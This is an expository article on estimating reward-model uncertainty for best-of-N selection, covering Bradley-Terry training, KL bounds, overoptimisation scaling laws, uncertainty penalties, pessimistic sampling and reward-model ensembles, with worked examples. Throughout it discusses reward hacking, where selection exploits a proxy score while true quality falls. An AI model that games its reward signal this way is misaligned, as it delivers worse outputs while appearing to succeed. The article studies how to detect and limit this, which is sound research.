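# Uncertainty estimates for reward models at inference time: ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Mahalanobis distance

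## Reward models, best-of-N selection and unreliable scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should reflect how good people would judge the response to be. During training, reinforcement learning can use these scores to push a language model towards higher-scoring responses. After training, developers can use best-of-N selection, a simpler procedure that leaves the language model's weights unchanged. They sample N responses to the same prompt, score each one with the reward model, and return the response with the highest score.

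Some high scores are wrong, so researchers have tried estimating the uncertainty of each response's score and subtracting a multiple of that estimate from the score before choosing a response. The estimate should be large where the score may be wrong. An ensemble measures how far several reward models disagree. Monte Carlo dropout measures how much one model's score varies when random parts of the network are switched off, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far the network's internal activations for a response lie from those for familiar examples. Whether any of these estimates is higher for wrong scores depends largely on why the scores are wrong.

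### Training on pairs of responses

The training data are comparisons. A labeller reads two responses to one prompt and marks the better one; nobody writes down a score. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new output layer that yields a single number, and training has to find scores that fit the labellers' choices. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it reads

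P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the labeller's preferred response 2 points higher than the other response, 0.69 when the scores are tied, and 2.13 when it scores the other response 2 points higher.

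The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the loss. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because the two responses in a pair always share a prompt. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing on its own. This is harmless for best-of-N. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, so its values are wrong but it still ranks all responses correctly. The constant becomes a problem when comparing scores from separately trained reward models, as an ensemble does.

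### Best-of-N and its distance from the original model

Best-of-N changes which responses users get, and the usual measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Each response has a ratio of its probability under best-of-N to its probability under the original model, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-N returns. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

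A short calculation gives its size. Rank all the responses that the model might produce for a prompt by their score, and label each with its quantile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. One random sample has a u that is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of N such values has density N·u^(N−1), so the divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)), or log N plus (N−1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/N, and the total is

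log N − (N−1)/N.

In nats (units based on the natural logarithm), this is 0.64 for N = 4, 3.17 for N = 64 and 5.24 for N = 512. Each doubling of N adds less than 0.7 nats.

Papers on the subject long treated this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. For any N, best-of-N can at most return the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the N samples are unlikely to include repeats, which requires N² times the probability of the most likely response to be far below 1. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition, but short answers may not.

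### The rise and fall of the gold score

A reward model returns a proxy score, which stands in for a gold score, the measure of quality that people care about. The gold score may be a human judgement, a checked answer or the output of a much larger reward model. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the gold score changes as selection on the proxy score becomes stronger. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they sampled responses from a GPT-3 series language model, selected the one with the highest proxy score, and measured its gold score.

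The proxy score went on rising with N. The gold score rose, peaked and came down again. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's average gold score set to zero, the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

fitted the best-of-N results well. It peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, which is a better check than a fit made after the fact. (On the scale of d the step is smaller than it looks, from about 2.4 to 3.2.) Larger proxies had a smaller β and so a gentler fall, and more training comparisons helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance.

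In reward hacking, or overoptimisation, the proxy score climbs while the gold score stalls or falls. This is partly the winner's curse from auction theory, a comparison that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) makes. The highest bid tends to come from the bidder who overestimated most, and the highest of N proxy scores tends to belong to a response that the proxy overrates. But the winner's curse alone need not make selection harmful. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are Gaussian. Then the expected gold score rises by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) for each one-point rise in the proxy score. The selected response's gold score is lower on average than its proxy score, but increasing N never lowers the expected gold score.

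So something else must explain the fall. Gao and colleagues expected the main cause to be responses that drift away from the reward model's training data, though they did not test this directly, and they left open that the noise might have a different shape. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out how the shape of the noise affects best-of-N when true quality has an upper limit. With Gaussian errors, the gold score keeps rising with N. With Laplace errors, which have fatter tails, it levels off. With still heavier tails, where errors are occasionally huge, it eventually falls back to that of a random response. If the errors are largest for the worst responses, even Gaussian errors can make best-of-N worse than random choice.

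The tail matters this much because best-of-N selects few responses from the rest of the distribution. Gui and colleagues point out that at N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1 per cent of proxy scores. By the same calculation, the share is more than 99 per cent at N = 512. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses but unreliable in that top 1 per cent, and its errors there would barely affect an average over a benchmark.

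The fall still sometimes happens with current models. Gui and colleagues scored 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. When a reward model from the Tulu family received the answers without the questions, correctness peaked at N = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at N = 256. With the questions included, they found no statistically supported fall for any of four reward models. On public data covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, falls were rare and all in code generation, but those pools held only 32 responses per prompt, and a curve that rises up to 32 may still turn later. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the gold score under best-of-N has at most one turning point as N increases, so it can improve steadily, decline immediately or follow the 2022 curve.

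### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about a prediction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data, and more data would reduce it. If a reward model's training set contains only three comparisons about inheritance tax, its scores for answers on that topic are unreliable, and three thousand comparisons would make them more reliable. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or disagreement in the labels, and more data doesn't remove it. If people are evenly split over which of two poems about autumn is better, ten thousand more labels would still be split about evenly.

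The term "out-of-distribution" describes the response, not the uncertainty about its score. A response is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the reward model's training data, for instance an answer in Japanese when all the training comparisons were English chat. Such a response usually brings epistemic uncertainty, but so does the tax question, even though it may look like ordinary English chat.

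More data may reduce epistemic uncertainty only slowly under strong selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and N up to 8,192. The highest gold score they could reach grew as √log M, where M is the number of training comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 per cent. They also simulated disagreement by drawing each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which made a third of the labels contradict the gold ranking. The same growth law still fitted, though slightly less closely.

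### Reward models that predict their own spread

An ordinary reward model does not output a separate estimate of its uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds one. Its model, PURM, returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and treats the score as a draw from the Gaussian with those parameters. The probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ is then the average of sigmoid(z) over a Gaussian z with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². Training needs only the usual comparisons. A wider spread makes a label more probable when the difference in means contradicts it and less probable when the difference agrees with it, so pairs with inconsistent labels should end up with wide distributions.

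Sun and colleagues measure a response's uncertainty by the average overlap between its distribution and those of many other responses, where 1 means the distributions are identical and 0 means they do not overlap. They do not use σ directly because, they argue, whether a spread is large depends on the distance between the means.

To test whether PURM's uncertainty tracks label noise, the researchers reversed a growing share of the training labels. An estimate of label noise should rise until half of the labels are reversed and then fall, because a dataset with every label reversed is wrong but consistent. PURM's average uncertainty followed this pattern, but the disagreement within an ensemble of five reward models did not. PURM's uncertainty was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, which the researchers took as a sign that it captures epistemic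 uncertainty too.

These results call for some caution because they come from the developers' own tests, which compare averages over whole datasets, whereas best-of-N selection requires a number that is accurate for each response. The formula also reveals less about σ than it appears to. If the two means are equal, the predicted preference is one half whatever the spread, so a pair on which labellers split evenly does not determine σ. Reversing half the labels pulls the means together, which raises the overlap even if no σ changes. An ordinary reward model's scores also move closer together when labellers disagree, with a best-fitting gap of only 0.41 for a 60:40 split. Finally, nothing in the loss fixes the predicted spread for responses far from the training data, so the result on Japanese and law may not carry over to other datasets.

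### Three causes of a wrong score

Best-of-N can return a very long answer that has a very high proxy score but is poor. One possible cause is that the answer is unlike those the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues describe the case where the longer answer was always the better one in the training data. The reward model keeps favouring longer answers at lengths that no labeller ever compared, even after longer answers stop being better.

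Noise in the labels for similar responses can also make a score unreliable. If 60 per cent of people prefer the better of two responses, the worse one will win a majority of ten independent labels about 17 per cent of the time, and a reward model that fits those labels will rank the two in the wrong order. This may happen even when the response is typical of the training data.

The score may also be wrong because the reward model learned a bias from its data. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length correlates with quality even where it doesn't cause it, and the model can learn to use length as a cue. Selection then favours longer answers that are no better. This can happen at ordinary lengths, with plenty of data and labels that all agree. The labels may be biased too. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.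 Their own experiment could not capture such errors, or the effect of label noise, because its labels came straight from the gold model.

A learned bias fits badly into the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, because more comparisons from the same source would entrench it and the labels need not be noisy. An estimator that reacts to unfamiliar responses could treat an answer favored by the bias as safe, while an estimator of label noise could penalize a good answer because people disagree about its subject. Readers therefore need to know whether bias, unfamiliarity or label noise raises each method's uncertainty estimate.

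## How an uncertainty penalty changes which response is chosen

An uncertainty penalty replaces the proxy score r with a penalised score,

r − λu,

where u is the uncertainty estimate for one response and λ, the penalty weight, sets how heavily it counts against the score. (The letter u stood for a quantile in the KL calculation above. From here on it is the uncertainty estimate.) Best-of-N otherwise works as before and returns the response with the highest penalised score. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary best-of-N.

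The idea of penalizing uncertainty comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and their results. If the record contains an action only twice, and it happened to go well both times, the agent will overestimate the action's value and cannot correct the mistake by trying it again. Optimism about rare actions makes sense when an agent can experiment, because trying them produces the missing data, but an offline agent does better to judge each action by a lower confidence bound, a value that the action's true worth probably exceeds. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) takes this principle of pessimism from a 2021 analysis by Jin, Yang and Wang and applies it to reward models. Best-of-N has the same limitation as an offline agent, since nobody labels the chosen response before the user receives it. Ideally, the penalty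 would bring r − λu down to the gold score or below for every response, while lowering the scores of good responses very little.

### An example with four candidates

Suppose that a language model has written four responses to one prompt. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | r | u | r − λu at λ = 1 | at λ = 5.5 | at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.35 | −1.0 |
| B | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.20 | 0.40 | −1.4 |
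| C | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.90 | −4.85 | −11.6 |
| D | 3.1 | 0.5 | 2.60 | 0.35 | −1.9 |

Ordinary best-of-N returns C. C scores 0.3 higher than D, but its uncertainty is 1.0 higher, so D overtakes it once λ passes 0.3. D is chosen until λ = 5, B between 5 and 6, and A above 6. A has both the lowest score and the lowest u of the four, so a very large λ in effect selects the response with the lowest uncertainty, whatever its reward score. The table doesn't show whether D is really better than C. The penalty has avoided a poor answer if C's gold score is 1.5, but has discarded the best one if it is 3.4.

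Adding 2 to every u would lower all four penalised scores by 2λ and leave their order unchanged. Only differences in u between responses to the same prompt can affect the choice. For example, a reward model trained on only three comparisons about inheritance tax may be unreliable on every answer to a tax question. If u is equally high for all the answers, it doesn't help best-of-N choose between them, but a developer could still use it to identify prompts where the reward model shouldn't be used.

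The values of r and u also need a common scale. Differences between Bradley-Terry scores are in log-odds, as is the standard deviation of several such scores for one response, but a distance between feature vectors has other units. If every u were multiplied by 10, the choice would switch from C to D at λ = 0.03 instead of λ = 0.3, so a value of λ from one paper means little in another. To account for this, Yu and colleagues rescale both quantities to mean 0 and variance 1 on a separate set of responses. But in their experiments λ = 1 means selection on the uncertainty estimate alone, which implies a weighted average, (1 − λ)r − λu, rather than their printed formula, r − λu. They got the best results with λ between 0.6 and 0.8, which would be a penalty weight of 1.5 to 4 in r − λu.

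Overestimates do most of the harm, because they can put a poor response first. An underestimate can remove a good response from contention, but among many samples there is often another nearly as good. But most uncertainty estimates are meant to be large when the score may be wrong in either direction, so the penalty lowers the scores of underrated responses even further.

Finally, u contains errors of its own, and best-of-N selects for them. The penalised score is another proxy, and a response can win because its r is too high or its u is too low. An accidentally low u will seldom coincide with a high r among 4 candidates but is much more likely to among 512, so an estimator that works at small N may do worse at large N.

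### The size and sign of the penalty

Subtracting λu is a sensible rule of thumb, but it leaves open whether u should be a standard deviation or a variance, and how large λ should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an answer from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. They replace the single score with a probability distribution over the scores that a response might deserve. Then they imagine an adversary who may swap this distribution for a less favourable one, at a cost of β for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The score that remains after the adversary's best move is

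effective score = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the distribution of scores. If that distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the expression equals μ − σ²/(2β) exactly. This is a penalised score in which u is the variance and λ = 1/(2β).

If the u column in the table holds standard deviations, this rule subtracts 2.25λ for C and 0.25λ for D, and D overtakes C at λ = 0.15. Squaring increases the penalty on the most uncertain responses and reduces it on the rest.

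The Gaussian formula can be inaccurate when the distribution has two peaks. If eight of ten reward models score a response at 3 and two score it at 0, the mean is 2.4 and the variance is 1.44. With β = 1, the exact effective score is 1.43 and the Gaussian formula gives 1.68, so the formula penalizes the response too little. With β = 0.25, the exact score is 0.40 and the formula gives −0.48, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The exact expression approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks, so the common rules for combining several models are special cases of it.

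Uncertainty can also raise a response's score. Hahami and colleagues also derive an effective score by Bayesian reasoning, treating e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging over the uncertain r. The result is +β log E[e^(r/β)], which is always at least the mean, and in the Gaussian case it is μ + σ²/(2β). Two responses with the same average score but different uncertainty would then rank in opposite orders under the two derivations. The reason to subtract uncertainty is therefore to guard against the reward model's errors, since probability theory alone doesn't justify it.

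The recommended λ depends on β, which best-of-N doesn't have. It can be roughly converted for best-of-N if the proxy scores for a prompt are Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The optimum of the RLHF objective then has a KL divergence of 1/(2β²) from the original model. Setting this equal to the best-of-N divergence, log N − (N−1)/N, gives a λ of about 0.56 for N = 4, 1.26 for N = 64 and 1.62 for N = 512. On this reasoning, stronger selection calls for a heavier penalty, though not much heavier. The conversion relies on a simplification by Hahami and colleagues, who used the same β for the policy's KL penalty and the adversary's cost but acknowledge that the two could differ.

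The formula also requires σ² to be calibrated, meaning it matches the real size of the errors. If an estimator reports standard deviations half as large as they should be, λ has to be four times larger to compensate. Hahami and colleagues suggest that developers who tune λ by hand may be unknowingly correcting for this kind of miscalibration. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test the recommended value.

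### A model in which the penalty provably helps

Yu and colleagues prove that a penalty can beat ordinary best-of-N in a deliberately simple setting. Each response is a vector of features drawn from a Gaussian centred on zero, and the gold score g is a weighted sum of these features. The proxy is also a weighted sum. It agrees with the gold score on a subspace V, a small set of directions in the feature space, but it also gives weight to directions outside V, which have no bearing on quality. Correctness might lie in V, for example, and the number of bullet points outside it. The proxy score is then

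r = g + s,

where s is the spurious part.

Let σ_g and σ_s be the standard deviations of g and s, and let M_N be the average of the largest of N draws from a standard Gaussian. M_N is 1.03 for N = 4, 2.34 for N = 64 and 3.04 for N = 512, and it grows roughly as √(2 log N). Someone who could see the gold scores would select a response with an average gold score of σ_g·M_N. Best-of-N selects on r, whose standard deviation is √(σ_g² + σ_s²), and the gold part accounts for only σ_g²/(σ_g² + σ_s²) of the winning proxy score. Multiplying these together gives

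average gold score under best-of-N = σ_g·M_N / √(1 + σ_s²/σ_g²).

When the spurious part of the reward model's score has the same spread as the true part, best-of-N reaches 1/√2, or 71 per cent, of the attainable gold score. When the spurious part has twice the spread, best-of-N reaches 45 per cent. Random noise in the uncertainty estimate u has the same effect. Even with a perfect reward model, selection on the penalised score would reach only 71 per cent if λ times the noise in u had the same spread as the gold score.

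Now let u be the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside V, possibly with some error, and let λ be at least as large as the length of the proxy's weight vector outside V. Up to a constant factor, the average shortfall from the best available gold score is then at most

λ(√T + ε),

where T is the total variance of the features outside V and ε is the largest additive error in u. (If u also understates the length by some proportion, λ has to be larger to make up for it.) N does not appear in this bound. The shortfall of ordinary best-of-N, by contrast, is 29 per cent of σ_g·M_N when the spreads are equal, and it grows without limit.

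If u has no error, the spurious part of a response's score, s, never exceeds λu, so the penalised score never exceeds the gold score. The selected response's gold score is therefore at least as high as its own penalised score, which is at least as high as the penalised score of the truly best response. This means the selected response's gold score falls short of the best response's gold score by at most λu − s, the gap between the best response's gold and penalised scores. For the best response, s is zero on average and u is on average no larger than for any other response, because being best on features inside V carries no information about the features outside it.

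This last step assumes that the true and spurious parts are uncorrelated. Yu and colleagues state their theorem for any covariance between features, but the proof needs this condition. Two directions at right angles in feature space can still carry correlated features, such as length and informativeness. If the two parts are correlated, the best response lies further outside V as N grows, so its penalty also grows and the bound no longer holds for all N.

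The bound can also be very loose, because T adds up the variance in every direction outside V. Take σ_g = σ_s = 1, λ = 1 and 100 directions outside V, each with variance 1. The length of a vector with 100 such components is about 10, give or take 0.7, so every candidate receives nearly the same penalty, and the remaining differences are mostly unrelated to s. By a rough calculation, the gold score for N between 64 and 512 is about two thirds of the attainable maximum, slightly below the 71 per cent that best-of-N reaches with no penalty. The penalty would improve on ordinary best-of-N only when N reached the tens of thousands. With a single direction outside V, the guaranteed score overtakes that of ordinary best-of-N at an N of about 190. A distance measure is therefore more useful when the reward model's errors lie along a few directions than when they are spread over many.

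The model also does not reproduce the problem that motivates it, which is that the gold score can fall as N grows. Even without a penalty, the average gold score in the model is a fixed share of σ_g·M_N and keeps rising with N, as in the Gaussian case of the previous section. Heavy-tailed errors, or errors that are largest for the worst responses, can make the gold score fall, but the theorem does not cover them. Yu and colleagues say the setting is meant to aid intuition, not to model language or rewards realistically. In one of their experiments, however, accuracy did fall under ordinary best-of-N, and the penalty prevented most of the fall.

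### Restraining the selection as a whole

Another family of methods limits how far the distribution of returned responses can move from that of the original language model, without using a separate u for each response. These methods assume that the reward model is most accurate for typical responses.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this approach in terms of two quantities. One is ε, now the root-mean-square error of the proxy over the original model's ordinary responses. The other is coverage, C, which measures how much more probable good responses would have to become. If a tenth of the original model's responses are correct and the aim is to return only correct ones, each has to become ten times more probable, and C = 10. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with scores between 0 and 1, the expected loss of best-of-N relative to this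 aim is at most

C/N + ε√N.

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second rises, because best-of-N can make any single response up to N times more probable. If the reward model's worst errors are on the responses whose probability rises most, its average squared error on the returned responses can reach Nε². With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000 it is 1, which is the whole range of scores. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which best-of-N loses about this much. Even with the ideal N, its worst-case loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while no algorithm can guarantee a loss much below √C·ε.

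Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, matches that limit up to a constant. It is designed to sample from the distribution that maximises the average proxy score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the original model. This divergence averages the squared relative change in each response's probability, so it rises steeply when a few responses become far more likely. In the solution, a response with score r has a weight of (r − t)/β if r is above a threshold t, and zero otherwise, with t chosen so that the weights average 1. The algorithm estimates t from N samples, then goes through samples one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.

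For the four candidates above, setting β = 0.1 gives a threshold of 3.05 and probabilities of 88 per cent for C and 12 per cent for D. Raising β to 1 lowers the threshold to 1.78 and changes the probabilities to 41 per cent for C, 33 for D, 21 for B and 6 for A. No value of β makes D more likely than C, since the weight depends only on the proxy score. The method protects against a misleading top score by spreading probability over more candidates, whereas an uncertainty penalty can reverse their order.

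For a fixed β, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. Huang and colleagues call an algorithm with this property scaling-monotonic, though its performance may still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the guarantee. The best β depends on C and ε, which a developer will not usually know. In tests with the language model Phi-3-Mini on grade-school mathematics, using the weakest of four reward models, ordinary best-of-N at N = 8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to the original model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9 per cent. Across all twelve combinations of task and reward model, InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in eight, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

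Yu and colleagues object that this is too cautious. A constraint on the whole distribution treats every unusual response alike, including those that the reward model scores correctly, and they point out that InferenceTimePessimism seldom beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Huang and colleagues, who share a co-author, Adam Block, with Yu's paper, had already offered an explanation for the small gains. When answers are simply right or wrong, every correct response has to become more probable by the same factor, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is then already close to optimal. They expect a clearer advantage on tasks with graded quality, such as judging whole proofs, but did not test this. Their explanation accounts for the weak results but does not show that the method is less cautious than Yu and colleagues claim. Huang and colleagues also concede that their measure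 of reward error may make the bounds conservative.

Regularised best-of-N is closer to a penalty on individual responses. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add a term to the proxy score that favours responses similar to the others in the sample, so a dissimilar response needs a higher proxy score to be chosen. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, call this the Wasserstein variant, after a measure of the distance between distributions, and also describe a variant based on KL divergence. For a single returned response, the KL divergence from the original model is minus the logarithm of the response's probability under that model, so the KL variant penalises improbable responses.

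Both terms can be written as λu, where u is either the average distance to the other samples or the negative log-probability, so both can move D ahead of C. But they measure how unusual a response is for the *language model*, and a response can be typical of the language model yet unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the Wasserstein variant improved on best-of-N as N grew, and criticise it mainly for the computation it requires. It compares every pair of responses, which takes about 2,000 comparisons for N = 64 and 131,000 for N = 512.

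Khalaf and colleagues instead keep the proxy score as it is and tune how strongly selection relies on it, which they call hedging. In Soft Best-of-N, the chance of returning each of the N responses is proportional to e^(κr), where κ (their λ) ranges from 0, which gives a random choice, to infinity, which gives ordinary best-of-N. With κ = 1, the four candidates above would have probabilities of 10, 18, 41 and 30 per cent. Best-of-Poisson returns the highest-scoring response but draws the number of samples at random. If the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the theoretical optimum's for the same average proxy score.

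HedgeTune, their procedure for choosing the setting, searches for the point at which the gold score stops rising, relying on their proof that the score has at most one turning point. It needs gold scores for a sample of responses, which a developer might get from human judges or a larger reward model. Yu and colleagues find only limited gains over best-of-N. They suggest this is because the KL divergence of best-of-N grows only as log N, so best-of-N is already a mild form of KL regularisation and adding more changes little. For best-of-N itself, HedgeTune can at most find the N with the highest gold score. It cannot raise the gold score at a given N, as a penalty might if it removed overrated responses.

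How cautious selection is should depend on how errors behave among the highest scores. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that pessimistic methods often prevent selection from finding unusually good responses. They show that optimism works better when rewards are light-tailed, because the highest scores then tend to belong to excellent responses, and that pessimism works better when rewards are heavy-tailed. This agrees with what Gui and colleagues found in *Whether or Where?* for Gaussian and heavy-tailed errors. Best-of-Tails adapts to the tail by using Tsallis divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL and chi-squared divergences, and it outperformed fixed strategies in tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. However, a heavy upper tail of proxy scores could come from a few excellent answers or from a few badly overrated ones,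 and telling these apart requires information about individual responses beyond their scores.

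## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of K reward models that are trained on the same preference data and then score the same responses. The spread of the K scores for a response is the uncertainty estimate u. If the training data are sufficient to determine how good a response is, the members of the ensemble should give it similar scores. Otherwise, each member's score depends on random differences in training, such as its initial weights, and the scores vary more.

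### From several scores to one choice

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) builds each ensemble from five copies of one pretrained language model. Each copy gets a new output layer with different random starting weights, then trains on the same comparisons in a different random order. At selection time, every member scores every candidate, so best-of-64 with five members takes 320 scores.

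Suppose that three ensemble members scored each of the four candidates above, and that r is the mean of a candidate's three scores and u is their standard deviation.

| Candidate | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.96 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.52 |
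| C | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.28 |
| D | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.98 |

Coste and colleagues compare three scoring rules. The first takes the mean, which ignores disagreement and returns C. One member that badly overrates a response can still carry it to the top under this rule. The worst-case rule takes the lowest of the K scores and returns D. It has no penalty weight to tune, and it protects against an overrated response as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it. The last rule subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, and it returns D for any λ between 0.15 and about 5.6. (The table divides the squared deviations by K − 1. Coste and colleagues divide by K, which only rescales λ.)

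The worst-case rule becomes more conservative as the ensemble grows, because the lowest of many scores tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. For Gaussian scores, the lowest is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three members, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. The rule is therefore roughly equivalent to subtracting λ standard deviations from the mean, with λ increasing with the ensemble size K.

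These rules don't help if the members make the same mistake. Suppose that C is a long, padded answer and that all three members learned to favour length. They might score it 3.5, 3.4 and 3.3. The mean is still 3.4, but the standard deviation is now 0.1, the smallest of the four, and every rule returns C. A heavier penalty widens C's lead over D, because it lowers D's score more.

Each member's score is the gold score plus an error b that all members share and an error e of its own. The spread of the scores depends only on e. Averaging also reduces only e, and with five members whose own errors are independent, it removes 80 per cent of the variance of e. The penalty therefore measures the part of the error that averaging has already reduced, and it contains no information about b. It can still help, because the remainder of e is larger for some responses than for others, but it may well add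 less to a good average than the example suggests.

With few members, u is also a rough estimate. If the possible scores for a response follow a Gaussian, the standard deviation of the members' scores will be less than half the true value about 9 per cent of the time with five members and 22 per cent with three. If a five-member ensemble scored 512 equally unreliable candidates, about 46 would seem at least twice as reliable as they are. Even so, Coste and colleagues found little difference in the final gold score between four members and five.

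### Centring the scores

Member 3's scores for a prompt are fixed only up to a constant, so adding 3 points to its scores for all four candidates changes no member's ranking of them. C's scores become 4.9, 3.4 and 4.9, and D's become 3.6, 3.1 and 5.6. C still leads by 0.3 on the mean, because the shift raises both means by 1. But C's standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 0.87 and D's rises from 0.5 to 1.32, so D now looks less reliable than C. C now also has the higher minimum, and all three rules select it.

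Such offsets can cause problems even though they add the same amount to every candidate's mean. Their effect on the variance differs between candidates, because it also depends on whether the members with high offsets scored that particular response high or low.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) deals with this during training by adding a small penalty on the square of r(x, winner) + r(x, loser). The penalty pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero, which removes most of the freedom to shift them together. In best-of-N, one can also subtract each member's average over the N candidates from its scores. This removes any offset exactly, though u then depends a little on which other candidates are in the sample. In the table above, member 1 gave every candidate its highest score and member 3 gave every candidate its lowest. Centring reduces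 C's standard deviation from 1.5 to 0.83 and D's from 0.5 to 0.18, so C still stands out.

Offsets can be large in practice. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer to the question of who created Superman. The researchers also measured the disagreement on RewardBench, a public collection of prompts that each come with an accepted and a rejected response. On a scale from 1 to 20, the variance of the ten scores for an accepted response averaged between 4.2 and 5.6 in the four categories, so a typical standard deviation was a little over 2.

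Much of this variance disappeared when Banerjee and colleagues subtracted the rejected score from the accepted one, which cancels any offset. The average variance of the difference was 2.37 on chat, 1.56 on safety, 0.80 on harder chat and 0.09 on reasoning. If the ten models' errors on the two responses were unrelated, the variance of the difference would be twice that of a single score. Assuming for simplicity that each error is an offset plus an unrelated remainder, offsets account for about 72 per cent of the raw variance on chat and 99 per cent on reasoning. An uncentred u on reasoning prompts would therefore measure almost only offsets.

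The variance of the score difference may be small for reasoning because each of the ten models gives the two answers nearly equal scores, even if the models disagree on which answer is right.

### Where the diversity comes from

Centring matters only if the members differ in some useful way, and an early test was discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving fine-tuned ensembles on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each member had its own output layer and its own random resampling of the data, in which every comparison had an equal chance of counting double or not at all. They first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label next, but choosing those on which the members disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random.

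To find out why, they measured the error of each prediction. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted preferences as the truth, then trained ensembles on part of the data with labels drawn from those predictions. They measured the error on each pair as the KL divergence between the ensemble's predicted preference and the first model's. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities, which offsets in the members' rewards don't affect.

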